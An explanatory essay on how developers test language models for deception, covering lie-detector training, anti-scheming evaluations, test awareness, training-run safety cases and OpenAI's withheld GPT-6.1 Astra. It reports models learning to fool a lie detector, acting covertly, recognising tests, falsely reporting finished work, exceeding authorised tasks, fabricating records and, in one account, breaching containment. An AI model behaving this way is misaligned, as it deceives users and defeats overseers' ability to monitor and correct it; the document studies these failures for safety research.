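Running the deception check on a language model would require a complete model of every conversation it might have and everyone it might talk to, which nobody can write. A program also can't hold a real user's decision fixed to see whether the language model would then have answered honestly.

Developers therefore use two rougher kinds of test. A lie detector, a program trained to recognise deceptive answers, scores one response at a time. A test suite runs a trained model through many tasks and counts how often it misleads someone. The table loosely compares both with the parts of a shield, though developers do not call these systems shields.

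| Part of the shield | Lie detector | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | One response | A trained model, or a version saved partway through training |
| Check | A score computed from the model's internal activity | The share of tasks in which the model misleads someone |
| Fallback | A human reviewer's verdict | The previous model, or a halt to training |

The lie detector corresponds to a per-action shield, and the test suite to a whole-policy shield.

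### Lie detectors in preference learning

In preference learning, developers show a model pairs of responses and train it towards the one that people prefer. Someone who doesn't know the facts may prefer a pleasant lie, and reviewers who check the facts are expensive. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests a compromise in which a lie detector screens all the responses and sends only the suspicious ones to these reviewers.

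DolusChat is a dataset of about 65,000 examples, built with the help of language models. Each example contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that it happened.

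The detector is a simple statistical classifier. It reads the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, for which it received the correct labels. A program then labelled the remaining pairs in place of human reviewers. It gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that the detector missed a reward of 2, and a lie that the detector caught a reward of −1. The probability that the label favoured the lie was

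P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)),

which is 73% for a missed lie. For a caught lie the formula gives 12%, although Cundy and Gleave state 5%.

The detector here acts only as a penalty, lowering the reward for the lies it catches without blocking them. If it catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, compared with 1 for telling the truth. By that calculation, a detector that catches more than a third of lies should be enough to make honesty earn more than indiscriminate lying.

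In practice, the detector had to be much better than that, and how much better depended on the training algorithm. Cundy and Gleave compared two algorithms, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and a second model, trained on the labels, scores them. GRPO therefore explores more than DPO.

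| Algorithm | Lies caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to more than 85% when the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of them. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. A model trained against an imperfect detector can thus learn to pass the detector's checks without becoming honest.

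Honest models were more likely when the detector caught more lies, when the algorithm explored less, and when training kept the model close to its starting point. GRPO controls that closeness through its objective,

J = R − β · D(π, π₀),

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model π has moved from a reference model π₀, and β sets how much that distance costs. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought the share of lies close to zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

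The reference model π₀ is a weaker safeguard than the shield's reference policy. It pulls the learner back but never replaces it, and nobody had shown that it was honest. Cundy and Gleave had fine-tuned it on the preferred answers, and with a detector that catches 70% of lies, their labelling rule prefers the lie in 25% to 30% of pairs, depending on which figure for caught lies is right.

The researchers recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, preferring algorithms like DPO, strongly penalising departures from a trusted model, and reserving a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. Catching more lies requires more reviews because the detector also flags more truthful answers. Raising its catch rate from 68% to 91% meant letting it flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%.

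Even the best of these models would fail the formal check, which rejects any policy that deceives in even one setting. The low rates are also uncertain because GPT-4o, which judged whether answers were lies, disagreed with human judges 9% of the time, about as often as a measured lying rate of 8%. The experiment used one dataset and a fixed rule in place of human labellers, and Cundy and Gleave do not know whether the results would hold for much larger models.

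The detector also covers a narrow kind of deception. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the preceding context directly contradicts it. A flight-booking assistant that hides a failed booking by staying silent or by hinting that the trip is a bad idea would not meet that definition.

Developers also use detectors to monitor models while they perform tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds an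 estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It is closer to an alarm than to a shield because it reacts to actions the model has already begun.

### The anti-scheming tests of 2025

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured deception across whole models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing something else. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

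The researchers then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to report violations and refuse any task it cannot do honestly. Other researchers had independently built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, to test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. In these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

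Training produced a smaller improvement on a second test, which used OpenAI's internal collection of conversations that resemble real use. These include cases in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it has not. Training reduced deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests measure deception differently, so their rates are not directly comparable, but OpenAI says it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

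Showing that a model acted deliberately requires some test of intention. The researchers read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning the models write out before they act, rather than recalculating payoffs as in the war game. This evidence is reliable only to the extent that the written reasoning matches whatever produces the behaviour. OpenAI therefore warns developers against training that directly rewards or penalises the reasoning.

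The study evaluated a training method, and no release depended on its result. OpenAI acknowledges that if covert actions disappear after training, the model may have stopped scheming or may have become better at hiding it, and the two can look the same from outside. A developer who used the same tests to decide whether to release a model would face this ambiguity.

### When models recognise a test

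One sign of this problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they added such thoughts, covert actions became rarer. Awareness of being tested also rose after the anti-scheming training, so it may account for part of the fall in covert actions. Reinforcement learning aimed only at making models more capable also raised this awareness.

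Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tasks it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 8%. If later training teaches it to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, though its behaviour in real use has not changed. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely. The war game avoids this problem because the signaller observes only its own type, so its policy cannot treat a check differently from an ordinary game.

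By 2026, a model that was asked whether it was in a test could identify standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. This shows that the tests contain enough clues for the model to recognize them, but it does not prove that the model thinks about whether it is being tested when no one asks.

The article describes an alternative by Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who also worked on the flight-booking experiment, and their team at OpenAI. The team takes real conversations between users and an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. They tried this with four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For one model, GPT-5.4, they recorded their predictions before looking at any data from real use.

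When the rate of any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed significantly from one model to the next, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is close to chance. The researchers also concluded that the method would have exposed an unexpected form of deception before release, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while telling users that it had searched the web.

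Replay works less well for agents that use tools, because another program has to imitate the tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in these imitations can reveal that a task is artificial. The same post reports that awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. Models that often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so a test may rank two models correctly even when it misestimates how often each one misbehaves. This helps a developer choose between a candidate and its predecessor, but it cannot establish that either is honest.

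### Safety cases for training runs

In 2026, OpenAI began to require evidence of good behaviour before training as well as before release. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to collect "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

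Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, to a model that is still changing. Sahbane and colleagues' shield evaluates an existing policy, but the policy that a training run will produce does not exist when the run begins. Reviewers therefore have to rely on earlier runs, tests of saved versions and safeguards that can stop the run if something goes wrong.

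Under the proposal described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that block progress. They should also hide the model's reasoning from automated graders and keep unalterable records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and other rules cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

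People make the final decision about a training run. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 reports that someone from another team must write a dissent identifying weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. Unlike a shield, which always gives the same answer for the same policy, these reviewers have to weigh evidence and may disagree.

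OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, but by November it was describing them as part of its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to each next stage.

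In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the proposal but doubts that completing every item on its list would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Investigators would then have to decide what the model intended.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

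On the day it published the proposal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarises the original Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always report its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

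OpenAI rejected the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept its base model, the version from before this round of reinforcement learning. According to the Journal, as quoted by thezvi, the company hopes to train that base model further and develop later GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, remained the public model. In the shield's terms, GPT-6.1 Astra was the candidate and GPT-6 Astra was the fallback. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

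The GPT-6.1 decision, which followed poor results in tests of behaviour, was separate from another halt that month. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training breached containment and gained limited access to the internet.

There is little public evidence about those tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse on two evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the report did not identify them. The press accounts give no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the decline was or how much deception OpenAI would have accepted. The accounts also do not establish why the model gave false reports. It may have learned that claiming success earned more reward, or it may have kept poor track of its own actions. Only the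 first could count as deception under the formal definition.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a possible trade-off. The model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline because rejecting the model did not by itself show how to train a better one.

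The next release shows that a model can pass the gate without improving on every measure. OpenAI published GPT-6.2's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, on November 17. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A rule that rejected any increase in misleading reports would have held back these models too.

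OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include a test called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says its tests for misleading users check whether a model hides or misrepresents obstacles that keep it from finishing a task, as the booking assistant hid the failed booking. If a developer judges each model mainly against the last one released, small declines could add up over several releases.

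### What it means to pass

Supporters of gates on whole models can point to deception that no single response reveals. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list large lakes and cite a web page. The agent found the right lakes but could not provide the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A filter that checked the final answer against the facts would have missed the deception, because the list was correct and only its source was misleading. Detecting it would require a record of the whole task.

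A record of one task can't test the whole model, since an assistant that never reports failures looks honest whenever nothing has gone wrong. A suite of test tasks can include both successes and failures. It also shows whether false reports have become more common, which was apparently the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

But test suites catch only the kinds of failure their designers thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees making limited use of a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. To look for such failures earlier, OpenAI now also uses AI agents that vary the tasks and adapt to a model's responses. These agents found a model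 that fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

Critics can object that the meaning of a pass is unclear if the suite doesn't define belief and intention. A model might pass because it is honest, because it recognises the tests, or because deceiving would not help it in any of the suite's situations. In a small game, the formal check can distinguish these explanations by recalculating the model's choices under altered conditions. The anti-scheming researchers came closest to this when they edited the models' reasoning, and that experiment made the good test results harder to interpret.

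The objection matters less when a model fails the test. Although passing cannot prove that a model is honest, a developer has reason to withhold an assistant that often tells users it has finished work it never did, whatever the cause. Counting false reports is stricter in this respect than the formal check, which allows a policy to mislead people as a side effect.

One way to make a pass more informative is to have outsiders examine the tests. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims:

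- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it when employees used them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The first and last claims address whether a model had a reason to deceive and whether anyone would notice, which a test score doesn't show. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants and falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

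OpenAI has since proposed that companies share such requirements. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
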